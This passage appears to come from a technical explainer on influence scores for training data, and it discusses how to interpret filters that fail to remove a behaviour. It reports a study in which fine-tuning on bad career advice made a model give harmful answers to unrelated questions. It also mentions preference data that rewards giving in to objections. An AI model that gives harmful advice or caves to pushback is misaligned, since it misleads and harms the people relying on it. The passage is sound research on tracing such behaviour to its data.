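Another test selected data for instruction tuning, which uses next-token loss. A model trained on the corrected selection averaged 66.9 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for additive scores. The paper did not test a preference loss. The correction's success in adding data also may not carry over to removing it, because the correction lowers the value of near-duplicates when data is added, while a failed filter leaves near-duplicates behind.

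### How to interpret a failed filter

If a behaviour persists after the top-ranked pairs are removed, the ranking may be wrong. The ranking may also be right about each pair, but enough similar pairs may remain in the data to produce the behaviour. A single removal can't show which explanation is correct.

Experiments on supervised fine-tuning show that influence scores can be informative even when the cause of a behaviour is spread across many training examples. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which it gave harmful answers to about 45% of unrelated test questions. Training on a random 5% of the examples produced roughly the same rate. Yet removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised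 it to almost 55%. They ran the training 12 times for each filter, so these differences are more reliable than differences between single runs.

The scores were more clearly useful when Paulo and colleagues ranked the data by score and trained on separate tenths of it. The harmful rate ranged from about 20 points below that of a random tenth to about 20 points above it. Similar pairs outside the chosen tenth can't compensate in such a test, because they are not in the training set. Running the same comparison on OLMo 3's preference pairs, with gradient-based scores for giving in to objections, would test influence more directly than removing another 60,000 pairs.

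A large drop in harmful answers after filtering shows that the removed pairs included some causes, but not that the scores predicted their effects. The toxicity judge didn't use the model, yet it also found pairs that mattered. Testing the scores' predictions requires recording the predicted change for each group before retraining and comparing it with the result, using the same measurement for both.
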